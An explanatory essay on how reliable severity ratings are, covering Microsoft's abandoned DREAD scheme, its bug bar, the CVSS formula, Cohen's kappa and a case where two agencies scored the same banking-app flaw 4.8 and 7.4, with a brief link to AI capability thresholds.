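# How reliable are risk ratings? DREAD, CVSS and the thresholds used for AI models

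## What would make a risk rating reliable?

A risk rating is a label or number that people assign to a possible harm so that a team can decide which harms to deal with first. Software security relies heavily on such ratings. In DREAD, an early Microsoft scheme that the company later dropped, engineers rated each threat on five qualities, such as the damage it could do. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a rater's answers about a software flaw into a number from 0 to 10, became an industry standard.

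Developers of AI models now make similar judgments. They describe in advance a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary, and someone then has to decide whether a particular model has reached it. If experienced assessors struggle to give an ordinary software flaw the same rating twice, judgments about AI models may be unreliable too.

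An ordinary flaw in the Android banking app MyPallete received two different severity ratings. NTT Data developed the app, and several financial institutions gave it to their customers. It did not properly check the certificate that proves a server's identity, so an attacker sitting between a customer's phone and the bank could pose as the bank. Analysts at IPA, the Japanese agency that received the report of the flaw, scored it 4.8 out of 10, or Medium. JVNDB's *Android App "MyPallete" vulnerable to improper server certificate verification* (2020) lists their answers to the CVSS questions. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the government institute NIST runs, scored the same flaw 7.4, or High.

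A CVSS rater answers eight questions, and the two agencies agreed on six of them. An attacker can reach the flaw over a network, the attack is hard to carry out, it needs no account and no action by the victim, the damage stays within the vulnerable component, and the app keeps running. The agencies disagreed on how much the attacker could read and alter. IPA answered "low" to both questions, and NVD answered "high". Both answers are defensible. IPA's entry describes the harm as eavesdropping on an encrypted communication, while the description that goes with NVD's score has an attacker spoofing servers and obtaining sensitive information, and how far that reaches in a banking app is debatable. But a bank that fixes High flaws at once and leaves Medium ones for the next release would fix this flaw at once if it consulted NVD and wait if it consulted IPA.

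INCIBE's *CVE-2020-5523* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, also lists the flaw at 7.4. Its description follows the American one almost word for word, so the institute probably copied the score along with the text. If so, the two scores of 7.4 don't count as two ratings against one, because a second rating is evidence only if the rater reached it independently.

### Severity and risk

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. The fuller definition in NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) is a weakness in the logic of software or hardware whose exploitation harms confidentiality, integrity or availability: roughly, who can read the data, who can change it, and whether the system works. Publicly listed vulnerabilities carry a *CVE number*, in this case CVE-2020-5523. The number lets two parties be sure that they mean the same flaw, which is what makes the comparison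 between the Japanese and American scores possible at all. It carries no information about how bad the flaw is. (The CVE Program's *Terminology* lists the bare word "CVE" as ambiguous, since people use it for the number, the record, the list and the program alike.)

A *threat model* is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and how. For a banking app, it might include a thief on a café's wireless network who forges a certificate, and a bank employee who sells customer data, which requires no software flaw. NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* more abstractly, as a form of risk assessment that models aspects of both the attack and the defense of a system, an application or a piece of data. DREAD rated the threats in such an account, whereas CVSS rates vulnerabilities.

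*Severity* is how bad the consequences of an attack would be and how easy the attack would be, judged from the flaw itself. *Risk* is the chance that harm occurs in a given setting, combined with the size of that harm. *Why CVSS does not equal risk*, from the software company Red Hat, defines risk similarly as the potential for loss or damage if a threat exploits a vulnerability. Suppose one bank has a million customers using the faulty app and another has a single copy on an unused test phone. The flaw is equally severe at both banks, but the risk is higher at the first. Risk can also change over time without any change in severity, for instance when someone publishes working attack code.

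FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, builds this distinction into the system. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* describes the base score as a measure of qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments, and FIRST states that people should not use CVSS to measure risk. But of the 196 CVSS users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed, 56 percent said CVSS forms part of their risk assessments, and 59 percent said it helps them decide which flaws to deal with first.

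Even a good estimate of risk would not settle what to do. CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination group, argues in *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* that the decision itself should be modelled, and that a number helps only if the data for the decision exist and the people involved agree on how to measure. Its example is a child's temperature. At 40.5°C a parent goes to the hospital without further debate, because everyone reads a thermometer the same way and doctors know what such a fever can mean. CERT/CC thinks vulnerability management does not yet meet either condition.

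The kind of scale a rating uses also matters. CVSS sorts its scores into None, Low, Medium, High and Critical. This is an *ordinal scale*, one that gives an order but no fixed distance between its steps. The labels show only that High is worse than Medium. The step from Medium to High may be larger or smaller than the step from Low to Medium, so the average of a Low and a Critical has no clear meaning. Numeric scores such as 4.8 and 7.4 look as if equal gaps between them represent equal differences in severity, but whether the CVSS formula justifies reading them that way is a separate question.

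### Agreement, consistency over time and validity

"Reliable" can mean several things when applied to a risk rating, and a scheme can have one of these properties without the others.

*Agreement between raters* is how far different people give the same case the same rating. The ratings of the MyPallete flaw are a small failure of agreement. How much agreement to expect depends partly on what the raters are judging. McHugh's 2012 guide to rater agreement for medical researchers gives two contrasting examples. Hardly anyone will differ on whether a patient with sepsis survived, but raters need training and checking to agree on the degree of redness around a wound. Judging whether an attacker's access to a bank customer's data is "low" or "high" seems much more like grading redness than recording survival.

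*Consistency over time* is the extent to which one person gives the same case the same rating on two occasions. While preparing their survey, Wunder and colleagues heard from an experienced CVSS evaluator who had rescored a vulnerability, with no new information, and arrived at a different score. To test for this, they had 59 participants rate some of the same flaws again nine months after the main survey, and 68 percent of these participants changed the severity of at least one flaw. Other fields have the same problem. McHugh cites a study of people reading bone-density X-rays in which the coefficients for readers' consistency with their own earlier readings ranged from 0.15 to 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. Some of the gap between IPA and NVD may therefore reflect no difference of opinion, and might have appeared if a single analyst had scored the flaw twice, months apart.

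*Validity* is how well a rating measures what it is supposed to measure. Testing it requires knowing what the rating is for and having evidence from outside the rating process, such as records of which flaws attackers later used or what the attacks cost. A severity rating that doesn't predict attacks may still measure severity well, but a team can't rely on it to measure risk.

Two raters can agree perfectly on ratings that have no validity. If both call a flaw High when its CVE number is even and Low when it is odd, they will agree on every flaw and give the same ratings a year later. If they rate 100 flaws, 50 with even numbers and 50 with odd ones, and attackers later exploit 5 from each group, then flaws rated High and flaws rated Low had the same 10 percent chance of exploitation. The ratings carry no information about attacks, and comparing the raters with each other would not reveal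 this.

Two analysts who learned from the same manual can share its mistakes, so they may agree and both be wrong. Disagreement about a matter of fact does show that at least one of them is wrong. McHugh's guide is therefore a little misleading when it interprets the percentage of ratings on which raters agree as the percentage of the data that is correct. The guide also quotes the statistician Jacob Cohen's remark that usually "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments", which directly undercuts that interpretation. Wunder and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches FIRST's published scoring examples. That is a sensible standard for whether people apply CVSS as its designers intended, but it cannot show whether the intended answers track harm.

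Disagreement still limits validity. If IPA and NVD analysts routinely put the same flaw in different bands, their ratings cannot all be good measures of the same quantity, even if the questions are sound. Studies of agreement are therefore worth doing first. They are also much easier to run, because they need only raters and some flaws, whereas a test of validity has to wait until attacks happen and someone notices them.

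### Agreement beyond chance: Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count the cases on which two raters agree. In an invented example, raters A and B each rate the same 100 flaws as high or not high.

| | B: high | B: not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: high** | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| **A: not high** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 flaws, so the observed agreement is 0.75. But A rates 75 percent of all flaws high and B rates 70 percent high, so they would often agree by chance. If they assigned ratings independently and at random at those rates, both would answer "high" in 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of cases and "not high" in 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. The chance agreement is the sum, 0.60.

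Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960. *Cohen's kappa* is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here gives (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. In other words, luck would leave A and B at odds over 40 of the 100 flaws, and their actual judgment removes 15 of those 40 disagreements. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance.

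The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a teaching handout on measurement in health, gives a starker example. Observer A answers "yes" for 20 subjects out of 100 and "no" for 80. Observers B and C each have 80% raw agreement with A, though C answers "no" every time. Kappa is 0.37 for B but zero for C. Similarly, a security analyst who rated every flaw "not high" would have high raw agreement with the correct ratings but a kappa of zero, so long as most flaws were in fact not high.

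It is harder to settle how large kappa should be. Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 table labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", which would cover the 0.375 above. McHugh thinks that label is far too generous and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. Wunder and colleagues, who use a different statistic, Finn's coefficient, label values from 0.21 to 0.40 "poor". It is safer to rely on the number than the label, and safer still to consider what people will use the ratings for.

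Kappa can be low when dangerous cases are rare, even if the raters are skilled. Suppose two raters are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82 percent of cases whatever the mix. By the formula in the University of York handout, their kappa is 0.64 if half the cases are dangerous but about 0.25 if only one in twenty is, because two raters who mostly answer "no" would often agree by chance. A low kappa on a set of mostly harmless cases may therefore be weaker evidence of unreliable raters than it appears, and kappas from studies with different mixes of cases cannot be compared directly. McHugh describes a laboratory study in which human and automated readings of samples agreed 94.2 percent of the time with a kappa of only 0.555. McHugh also points out that the chance correction assumes raters guess, which trained people may seldom do, and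 advises reporting both percent agreement and kappa.

Plain kappa ignores the order of the ratings, so it counts a Medium against a High as just as complete a disagreement as a Low against a Critical. *Weighted kappa* lets the analyst penalise larger gaps more heavily, but the result then depends on the penalties chosen. In the University of York handout's example, a family doctor and a health visitor each rated the physical health of 366 mostly elderly patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Plain kappa was 0.13. Weighted kappa was 0.23 when the penalties were proportional to the number of steps between the two ratings, and 0.35 when they were proportional to the square of that number. Merging the four grades into two also raised plain kappa, to 0.31, so a scheme can increase agreement by using fewer grades.

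Cohen wanted a committee of experts to choose the weights, but according to the handout, people probably use whatever their software offers. For security ratings, the weights should depend on what people do in response to each label. If a bank quickly fixes a High flaw but lets a Medium one wait, the one-step difference between IPA's and NVD's ratings of MyPallete is important, and weights that treat it as minor would make the scheme look more reliable than it is.

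## How did DREAD score threats, and why did Microsoft drop it?

DREAD came out of a *security push*, a period in which a Microsoft product team paused its ordinary work to look for security flaws. LeBlanc (2007), in *DREADful*, traces it to the company's first such push, for its Visual Studio programming tools. He and Michael Howard, a fellow Microsoft engineer, wrote *Writing Secure Code*, the handbook that spread the scheme. Slides from 2008 by Adam Shostack, who then ran threat modelling at Microsoft, date DREAD's arrival to the handbook's second edition, in 2002. Accounts of who invented it differ. Udell's *Threat modeling* (2004) quotes the handbook's credit to four Microsoft employees, including Howard, while *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a chapter of a university course text, names Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team.

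Microsoft's engineers already had STRIDE, a list of six types of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. STRIDE helped a team think of threats but didn't show which to deal with first, so DREAD was supposed to rank them.

### Five ratings and an average

An engineer rated each threat from 1 to 10 on five factors, with 10 as the worst. LeBlanc explains them roughly as follows:

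- *Damage potential* is how bad the consequences would be for this particular product. Almost any crash matters on a server, whereas a harmless crash in Notepad barely counts as a vulnerability.
- *Reproducibility* is how reliably the attack works once someone launches it.
- *Exploitability* is how much work it takes to launch. The worst case is an attack that a script can carry out without an account, since an attacker can turn that into a worm. At the other end are attacks that need an unusual configuration or an hour of setting up by hand.
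- *Affected users* is whether the attack would hit all users or only some.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an outsider would find the flaw. It is high if the flaw is already public and low if finding it takes intimate knowledge of the program's internals.

The DREAD score was the plain average:

DREAD = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) / 5

Whole-number ratings allow 100,000 possible combinations but only 46 possible scores, from 1.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.2. The average gives a point of damage the same weight as a point in any other category. It also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, although the ratings only rank threats. And it mixes severity with risk, because damage depends mostly on the flaw while discoverability depends on what outsiders know at the time.

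Microsoft recommended DREAD as a solution to disagreement over risk ratings. In *Improving Web Application Security*, a guide Microsoft published, Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003) start with a simpler method, in which a team rates probability and damage from 1 to 10 and multiplies the two. They object that team members usually won't agree on the ratings in such simple systems, so they recommend asking about more dimensions.

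Averaging the five ratings makes some statistical sense. If an engineer's errors on the five factors are unrelated and about equally large, some will cancel, and the average will typically be off by about 45 percent as much as a single rating (one divided by the square root of five). But an engineer who thinks people are exaggerating a threat will probably rate it low on several factors at once, and errors in the same direction don't cancel.

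The guide's other remedy was better. Meier and colleagues warned that a large scale makes it hard to rate threats consistently, so they offered three levels and described each one. Their table runs roughly like this:

| Factor | High (3) | Medium (2) | Low (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | Attacker gains full control or runs as administrator | Leak of sensitive information | Leak of trivial information |
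| Reproducibility | Works every time | Works only within a timing window | Very hard to repeat, even for someone who knows the flaw |
| Exploitability | A novice programmer could do it quickly | A skilled programmer could do it and repeat it | Needs extreme skill and deep knowledge every time |
| Affected users | All users, default configuration, key customers | Some users, non-default configuration | Very few users, obscure feature, anonymous users |
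| Discoverability | Published information explains the attack | Flaw is in a seldom-used part of the product | Flaw is obscure |

The team adds up the five numbers. A total of 12 to 15 is High risk, 8 to 11 is Medium and 5 to 7 is Low.

Engineers who disagree about a rating can refer to the descriptions, but several are ambiguous. A flaw that reaches one key customer through an obscure feature fits both the High and the Low description for affected users. The text just before the table also reverses the table's scale, giving 1 to High and 3 to Low. An engineer who followed the text and gave a threat the worst rating on every factor would get a total of 5, which falls in the Low band.

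In the guide's worked example, the threat of an attacker stealing login details by monitoring the network scores 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The total is 12, just enough for High, so lowering any one rating by one point would make it Medium.

A larger problem with adding the ratings is that an attack that does great damage can rank below one that does little. Under the guide's bands, an attack that gives full control of the system but rates low on everything else totals 7, or Low, and the guide says that a team may decide to ignore Low threats. An attack that leaks only trivial information but rates high on everything else totals 13, or High.

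### LeBlanc's counterexample and his repair

LeBlanc made the same point about the original 1 to 10 version in August 2007, criticizing his own book. He compared a well-known nuisance, such as pop-up windows, with a catastrophe that is hard to find, the heat death of the universe. He gave the nuisance 1 for damage, the catastrophe 1 for discoverability, and both 10 for everything else. Both score (1 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 8.2, a tie he calls an obvious malfunction.

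According to Cogley, in *Keep the numbers meaningful in Security Reviews*, the handbook mentions a partial fix, which is to always give discoverability a 10 because someone will find every flaw eventually. Under that rule the catastrophe scores 10.0 and the nuisance still scores 8.2, but a different factor can produce the same tie. A catastrophic attack that is public knowledge but takes enormous effort to launch scores 1 for exploitability and 10 for everything else, which again averages 8.2.

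To repair DREAD, LeBlanc first reduced the scale to high, medium and low, admitting that he had no idea what separates a discoverability of 6 from a 7. (Cogley's company made the same change after finding it too hard to choose consistently between 7 and 8 over 50 or more threats.) LeBlanc then split the factors by how stable they are. Damage, reproducibility and affected users tend to stay the same, so he combined them into a severity rating. Exploitability varies from one customer to another. A flaw that requires a user's account over the network is nearly useless against home computers of the time but may be easy to use inside a company. Discoverability can change overnight. He used exploitability and discoverability only to raise a threat's priority.

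With low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, severity is the damage rating plus an addition that depends on reproducibility and affected users:

- add 2 if those two ratings sum to 5 or 6
- add 1 if they sum to 4
- add 0 otherwise

This gives a severity from 1 to 5. The priority boost then depends on exploitability and discoverability:

- add 4 if both are high
- add 3 if one is high and the other medium
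- add 2 if one is high and the other low
- add 1 if both are medium
- add 0 otherwise

The total runs from 1 to 9, and LeBlanc attached actions to it, from "won't fix" at the bottom to a high-priority security bulletin at the top. His post doesn't put the two original cases through the new formula. The lower half of this table does, reading 1 as low and 10 as high:

| | Well-known nuisance | Hidden catastrophe |
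|---|---|---|
| Damage | 1 (low) | 10 (high) |
| Reproducibility | 10 (high) | 10 (high) |
| Exploitability | 10 (high) | 10 (high) |
| Affected users | 10 (high) | 10 (high) |
| Discoverability | 10 (high) | 1 (low) |
| **Original average** | **8.2** | **8.2** |
| New severity | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Priority boost | 4 | 2 |
| **New total** | **7** | **7** |

The two threats tie again. When exploitability is high, moving either discoverability or damage from low to high adds 2 to the total, so the formula still gives the two equal weight. The threats have different severities, 3 and 5, so a team that keeps severity as a separate number can tell them apart, but a team that acts on the total can't. Both the pop-ups and the end of the universe score two points above 5, the total that LeBlanc equates with a fix in the next service pack.

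LeBlanc wrote that Microsoft was not using the new formula much internally, that its security response team worked differently, and that nobody should apply any system, including his, without thinking. He also said he had to work hard to find nonsensical results in his spreadsheet, which is a little surprising given how his own opening example scores.

### Why Microsoft gave it up

Microsoft's security staff complained most often about the ratings that went into the DREAD formula, a problem that a better formula would not have fixed. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, gives the clearest account. He worked on the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), Microsoft's set of required security practices. In his example, two imaginary colleagues, a developer named Doug and a tester named Tina, find the same flaw in an administration page. It allows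 blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to the database through a web page and infers the answers from how the page behaves.

| Factor | Doug | Doug's reason | Tina | Tina's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | 5 | Attacker could read and alter data | 10 | Attacker could read and alter data |
| Reproducibility | 10 | Works every time | 10 | Works every time |
| Exploitability | 2 | Needs expertise and a lot of time | 10 | Free tools automate it |
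| Affected users | 1 | Only a small group | 10 | The group is administrators |
| Discoverability | 1 | No user page links to it | 10 | The address is easy to guess |
| **Average** | **3.8** | | **10.0** | |

Doug and Tina disagree for a different reason on each factor. On exploitability, Tina knows about tools that Doug doesn't, and telling him about them would probably settle it. On affected users, they have the same facts, but Doug counts the users while Tina considers how important they are. On damage, they give the same reason but differ by five points, because DREAD doesn't specify whether altering a database is a 5 or a 10. Sullivan worried most about this gap. The same person gives the higher score every time they differ, so averaging the factors doesn't cancel out any of the differences.

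Sullivan concludes that the team would certainly have fixed the flaw if Tina had found it first, but that if Doug had, there was a good chance the product would ship with it. He made up the numbers, so the example shows how two reasonable people could score the same flaw 6.2 points apart, but it doesn't show how often Microsoft's engineers did.

Shostack bases his objections on experience with many teams. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), he writes that people kept adding steps to the company's threat modelling without understanding the burden those steps would create. They added DREAD because the process "obviously" needed some way to manage risk. He says DREAD may work for some systems, but he thinks that for software it adds numbers without defining their scales, which makes a judgment look like the output of an algorithm.

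In a blog post, *The DREAD Pirates*, he says that without calibration, raters will be inconsistent, especially in the middle of the scale, where nobody can say what makes damage a 6 or a 7. People also tend to underestimate how easily outsiders will discover flaws in their own product. A team then draws a line, say at 6.5, and fixes everything above it, so a distinction that nobody can define sometimes decides whether a flaw gets fixed. In a mailing-list thread, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), he describes the haggling that follows. If 8 counts as critical and a threat scores exactly 8.0, someone will suggest lowering its discoverability from 7 to 6, which brings the score down to 7.8, and it is hard to say no without guidance on how the two ratings differ.

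Discoverability also makes the score unstable. A flaw may deserve a 1 on Monday and a 10 on Tuesday, after somebody posts it on a public mailing list. That change alone adds 1.8 to the average, enough to raise a threat's score from 5.4 to 7.2, past a threshold of 6.5, even though the software has not changed. A risk score should change when the danger does, but DREAD could not give Shostack what he wanted, a rating that a team could assign once and rely on when planning a release.

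According to Shostack, the objection that carried the most weight inside Microsoft was that DREAD clashed with how the company treated flaws reported from outside. A team could give a flaw 5.5 because it seemed hard to find and decide not to fix it. If an outside researcher then found the same flaw, it might require a critical update. Repeated disagreements between the two ranking systems led Microsoft to drop DREAD, he says. Sullivan's reason is that DREAD's results were too subjective to rely on. Both explanations can be true, but only Sullivan's is about agreement between raters. The two systems would have disagreed even if every engineer had given the flaw exactly 5.5.

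By 2011, Shostack was arguing in *Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* against rating threats during threat modelling. Developers already rank bugs when they meet to decide which to fix, so he wanted threat modelling to produce a list of bugs for that meeting, and people with security expertise to attend it.

It is unclear when Microsoft dropped DREAD. Meier, Mackman and Wastell's (2005) template for the successor to the 2003 guide has no section for rating threats, but in July of that year a blog on Microsoft's (2005) site still recommended a book that ranked threats with DREAD. In *The Security Development Lifecycle*, Howard and Lipner (2006) conceded that critics were right to call the earlier threat-modelling methods, including the one in Howard's own handbook, subjective and too dependent on security expertise.

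Shostack's 2008 paper criticises DREAD and describes a four-step process then in use (draw a diagram, list the threats, address them, check the work), none of which rates threats. Writers often cite the paper as evidence that Microsoft had abandoned DREAD by that year, but it gives no date for the change. In 2010, Sullivan wrote about DREAD in the past tense. Shostack's slides list seven threat-modelling processes from around the company and two more that belonged to single teams, so teams may well have stopped using DREAD at different times between 2005 and 2008.

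### The bug bar

Microsoft replaced DREAD with the *bug bar*, a list of flaw types, each with a severity level assigned in advance, so engineers no longer choose a number. As Sullivan describes it, an engineer picks the flaw's effect from the STRIDE list, records whether it affects a server or a user's own machine, and then adds details of scope, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how long the effects last. These answers lead to an entry marked Critical, Important, Moderate or Low.

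Sullivan also shows how to build the list into Microsoft's bug-tracking software. The program sets the severity level from the engineer's answers, and the engineer cannot edit it. The team may treat a bug as more severe than the bug bar requires, but never less. Sullivan says Microsoft never relaxed its internal rule that a team had to fix every security bug rated above Low before release, however close the deadline.

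Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* shows what the entries look like:

- **Critical:** an attacker with no account can run any code on a server over the network.
- **Important:** an attacker who has logged in can do the same. Another entry covers an attack on a user's machine that works only after "extensive user action". Typing in a web address is extensive, but clicking a link in an e-mail isn't.
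- **Moderate:** opening a Word document crashes the whole computer.
- **Low:** opening a web document crashes the browser, or a program leaks random fragments of memory.

The sample gives a full grid for attacks that disable a server. "Default" means the feature is switched on from the start or reaches more than 10 percent of users, and "special" means it needs customisation and reaches fewer. "Amplified" means a small attack causes a much larger disruption, and the server recovers after a few minutes.

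| Attacker and feature | Needs a restart | Temporary, amplified | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account, default | Important | Important | Moderate |
| No account, special | Important | Important | Low |
| Logged in, default | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Logged in, special | Moderate | Low | Low |

Doug and Tina would probably have found it easier to agree using this system. The sample rates database tampering by a logged-in attacker as Important in a default feature and Moderate in a special one. If their administration page is switched on from the start, it is a default feature however few people use it, so Doug's point about the small number of users no longer matters. Even if he insisted on Moderate, the team would have to fix the flaw before release. Microsoft's current list for its online services covers almost exactly their case, rating blind SQL injection that discloses no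 sensitive information as Moderate.

The bug bar gets this agreement partly by leaving out things that Tina and Doug argued about. It drops discoverability and all of exploitability except a few factual matters, such as whether the attacker needs an account. The result is close to a pure severity rating, so a team that wants to know how likely an attack is has to find out some other way. The bug bar also doesn't help when an engineer lacks information. If Tina knew that the same injection would let someone without an account run code on the server, she would choose a Critical entry, while Doug, who didn't know, would still choose an Important one.

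Something similar happened in public in 2002, when Microsoft was already publishing severity ratings in words. On a Wednesday in December, it released an Internet Explorer update and rated the new flaw it fixed as moderate. eWeek's *Security Expert Takes Issue with Rating of New IE Flaw* reports that a researcher disputed the rating on a mailing list the next day and accused the company of playing the flaw down. By Friday Microsoft had raised the rating to critical because the researcher had shown that the flaw was more serious than the company had realised (Fisher, 2002, *Microsoft Ups IE Flaw to Critical*). They disagreed about what an attacker could do, so a more precise definition of "moderate" would not have settled the argument.

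The sample also leaves much to judgment. A temporary outage is one from which the server recovers "shortly", and each product team decides what that means. An attack by someone without an account must be "easy to exploit" to count as Important. An attack by a logged-in user that stops a server until someone restarts it is Important if the server is a "high value asset", but Moderate in the grid, which doesn't include the server's value. Three examples for users' machines, including web browser cache poisoning, appear word for word under both Important and Moderate, which looks like a copying error. Microsoft's training page *Prioritize security issues* has a shorter version in which a Critical issue is one that "may cause critical impact for system users". That definition would be useless without the examples the page adds.

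A list written in advance can also go out of date. In 2010 Threatpost reported that the security expert Chris Wysopal had criticised Microsoft's severity levels for reflecting the time when they were created, when noisy worms were the main worry. Attackers had since turned to making money quietly through flaws in browsers and document readers. The sample does summarise Critical server flaws as "network worms" and cases where an attacker unavoidably takes over the server, and Microsoft's current classification for Windows keeps nearly the same wording. If Wysopal is right, two engineers could agree on a severity level that no longer matches the harm a flaw can do.

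### How strong is the case against DREAD?

LeBlanc continued to defend the five factors. He thought the model was fairly reasonable and that its biggest problem was how it combined the ratings. His main argument is that none of the factors implies another, and he considers such independence one of the strongest signs of a solid model. He offers no data to show that the factors are independent, and the 2003 guide gives some reason to doubt it. In that guide, a threat gets the top discoverability rating if an explanation of the attack has been published, and the top exploitability rating if a novice could carry out the attack. A published explanation makes the attack easier for a novice, so it can raise both ratings, and the average then counts the same fact twice.

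In an article for CODE Magazine after the Windows security push of 2002, Howard used the simpler method of multiplying damage by likelihood. He wrote that the choice of method hardly matters as long as the team is realistic and consistent. That may be true, but Sullivan and Shostack say teams could not apply DREAD consistently.

Various companies and government bodies still use DREAD, according to the 2026 course text, though it wrongly names STRIDE, which sorts threats but doesn't rate them, as DREAD's successor inside Microsoft. In the 2019 mailing-list thread, Adrian Sanabria wrote that his company's penetration testers, who attack clients' systems to find weaknesses, used DREAD and that its scoring was clear and consistent. Shostack replied that anyone who gets consistent scores is not using DREAD as its creators described it and must have added something, perhaps a set of examples of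 what counts as a 7 or a 3. This argument is slightly unfair, because it credits every success with DREAD to some other scheme. But he is probably right that such additions explain the consistency, and writing a set of examples would take little work. Sanabria then conceded that he had little to do with that side of the work and that his standard for consistency was low.

The arguments on both sides rest entirely on practitioners' testimony. Sullivan invented his example and was presenting the scheme that replaced DREAD. Shostack ran threat modelling at Microsoft and must have seen many ratings, but he gives no figures, and he would probably have heard more about the ratings people disputed than the ones they accepted. He also grants that DREAD may have reduced arguments about bugs. Neither Sullivan nor Shostack offers measurements showing that engineers agree more often when they use the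 bug bar. This would not be difficult to test. One group of engineers could rate thirty threats independently with DREAD while another group used the bug bar, and weighted kappa would measure how far each group agreed beyond chance.

However, the test would have to specify which version of DREAD it used. The handbook averages ratings from 1 to 10, the 2003 guide adds up ratings from 1 to 3, and LeBlanc's repair sorts threats into nine levels. The 2026 course text adds up ratings from 0 to 10 and describes what several of the scores on each scale mean. For example, it gives an 8 when the affected users are administrators, which would have settled one of Doug and Tina's disagreements. Engineers might agree with each other quite well when using that version but badly when using the handbook's.

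## How is a CVSS score computed, and what justifies the formula?

Someone who rates a flaw with CVSS answers a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, and a published formula turns the answers into a score, whereas an engineer using DREAD chooses the numbers directly. CVSS dates from 2003, when the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a US government advisory body, commissioned security experts from industry and universities to design a common way to describe the severity of a vulnerability. According to the NIST report *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), FIRST took the system over in 2005 and published version 1.0 that year, 2.0 in 2007, 3.0 in 2015 and 3.1 in 2019. Version 4.0 followed in 2023. The payment card industry adopted CVSS in 2007, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, adopted version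 3.0 as an international standard in 2016, according to FIRST's user guide.

### The eight questions

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines eight base metrics, each a question with two to four possible answers. Every answer except those about scope has a numerical weight. A flaw with unchanged scope and the worst answer to every other question scores 9.8. The last column of this table gives the new score if only one of that flaw's answers changes.

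| Metric | Answers and weights | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 | Adjacent 8.8, local 8.4, physical 6.8 |
| Attack complexity: does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 | High 8.1 |
| Privileges required: what kind of account does the attacker need? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 | Low 8.8, high 7.2 |
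| User interaction: must someone else do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 | Required 8.8 |
| Scope: can the attack cross into something under separate control? | Unchanged or changed | Changed 10.0 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three separate questions): how much does the victim lose? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | Low 9.4, none 9.1 |

Some answers cover more than their names suggest. "Local" includes a malicious document sent from another continent, because the attack begins only when the victim opens the file. "High" confidentiality loss can mean that the attacker reads everything, or that the attacker reads only some restricted data but its disclosure does direct and serious damage. The second meaning could explain why IPA and NVD answered differently for the MyPallete banking app. IPA's analysts may have considered how much data an eavesdropper would get, and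 NVD's how much harm it could do.

Scope, the least intuitive metric, changes when an attack on one component affects another component that a different security authority controls. This happens, for example, when an attacker breaks out of a virtual machine into the computer that hosts it.

Unlike DREAD, CVSS has no discoverability rating, because raters must assume that the attacker has already found the flaw. Raters also ignore the number of affected users. This removes two of the factors that Doug and Tina disagreed about, but anyone who cares about those factors has to consider them separately, as with the bug bar.

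### From answers to a number

If scope is unchanged, the formula is:

- loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
- impact = 6.42 × loss
- exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, so is the score, however easy the attack.

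A rater records the answers in a string called a vector. Each pair of abbreviations in it gives a metric and its answer. The vector for the 9.8 flaw begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, for the four questions about how easy the attack is, and ends with S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H, for scope and the three kinds of loss. An attacker can strike over the network, without difficulty, without an account and without anyone's help, and takes complete control of the vulnerable component. The calculation runs:

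- loss = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915
- impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

This is also the most common vector. Mell and colleagues found it in 9,979 of the 73,446 vulnerabilities (almost 14 percent) that NVD had scored with version 3.1 by January 2021.

If the victim has to click on something, the last weight in the exploitability line falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability then falls to 2.84, and the total of 8.71 rounds up to 8.8. Rounding is always upward, so even 8.701 would become 8.8. FIRST warns that careless programming can add another tenth, because many systems compute 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which a naive program would round up to 0.4.

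The two MyPallete scores come from the same formula, and both agencies' answers give an exploitability of 2.22. Two "low" losses give an impact of 2.51, while two "high" losses give 5.18. Adding exploitability and rounding up to one decimal place gives totals of 4.8 and 7.4.

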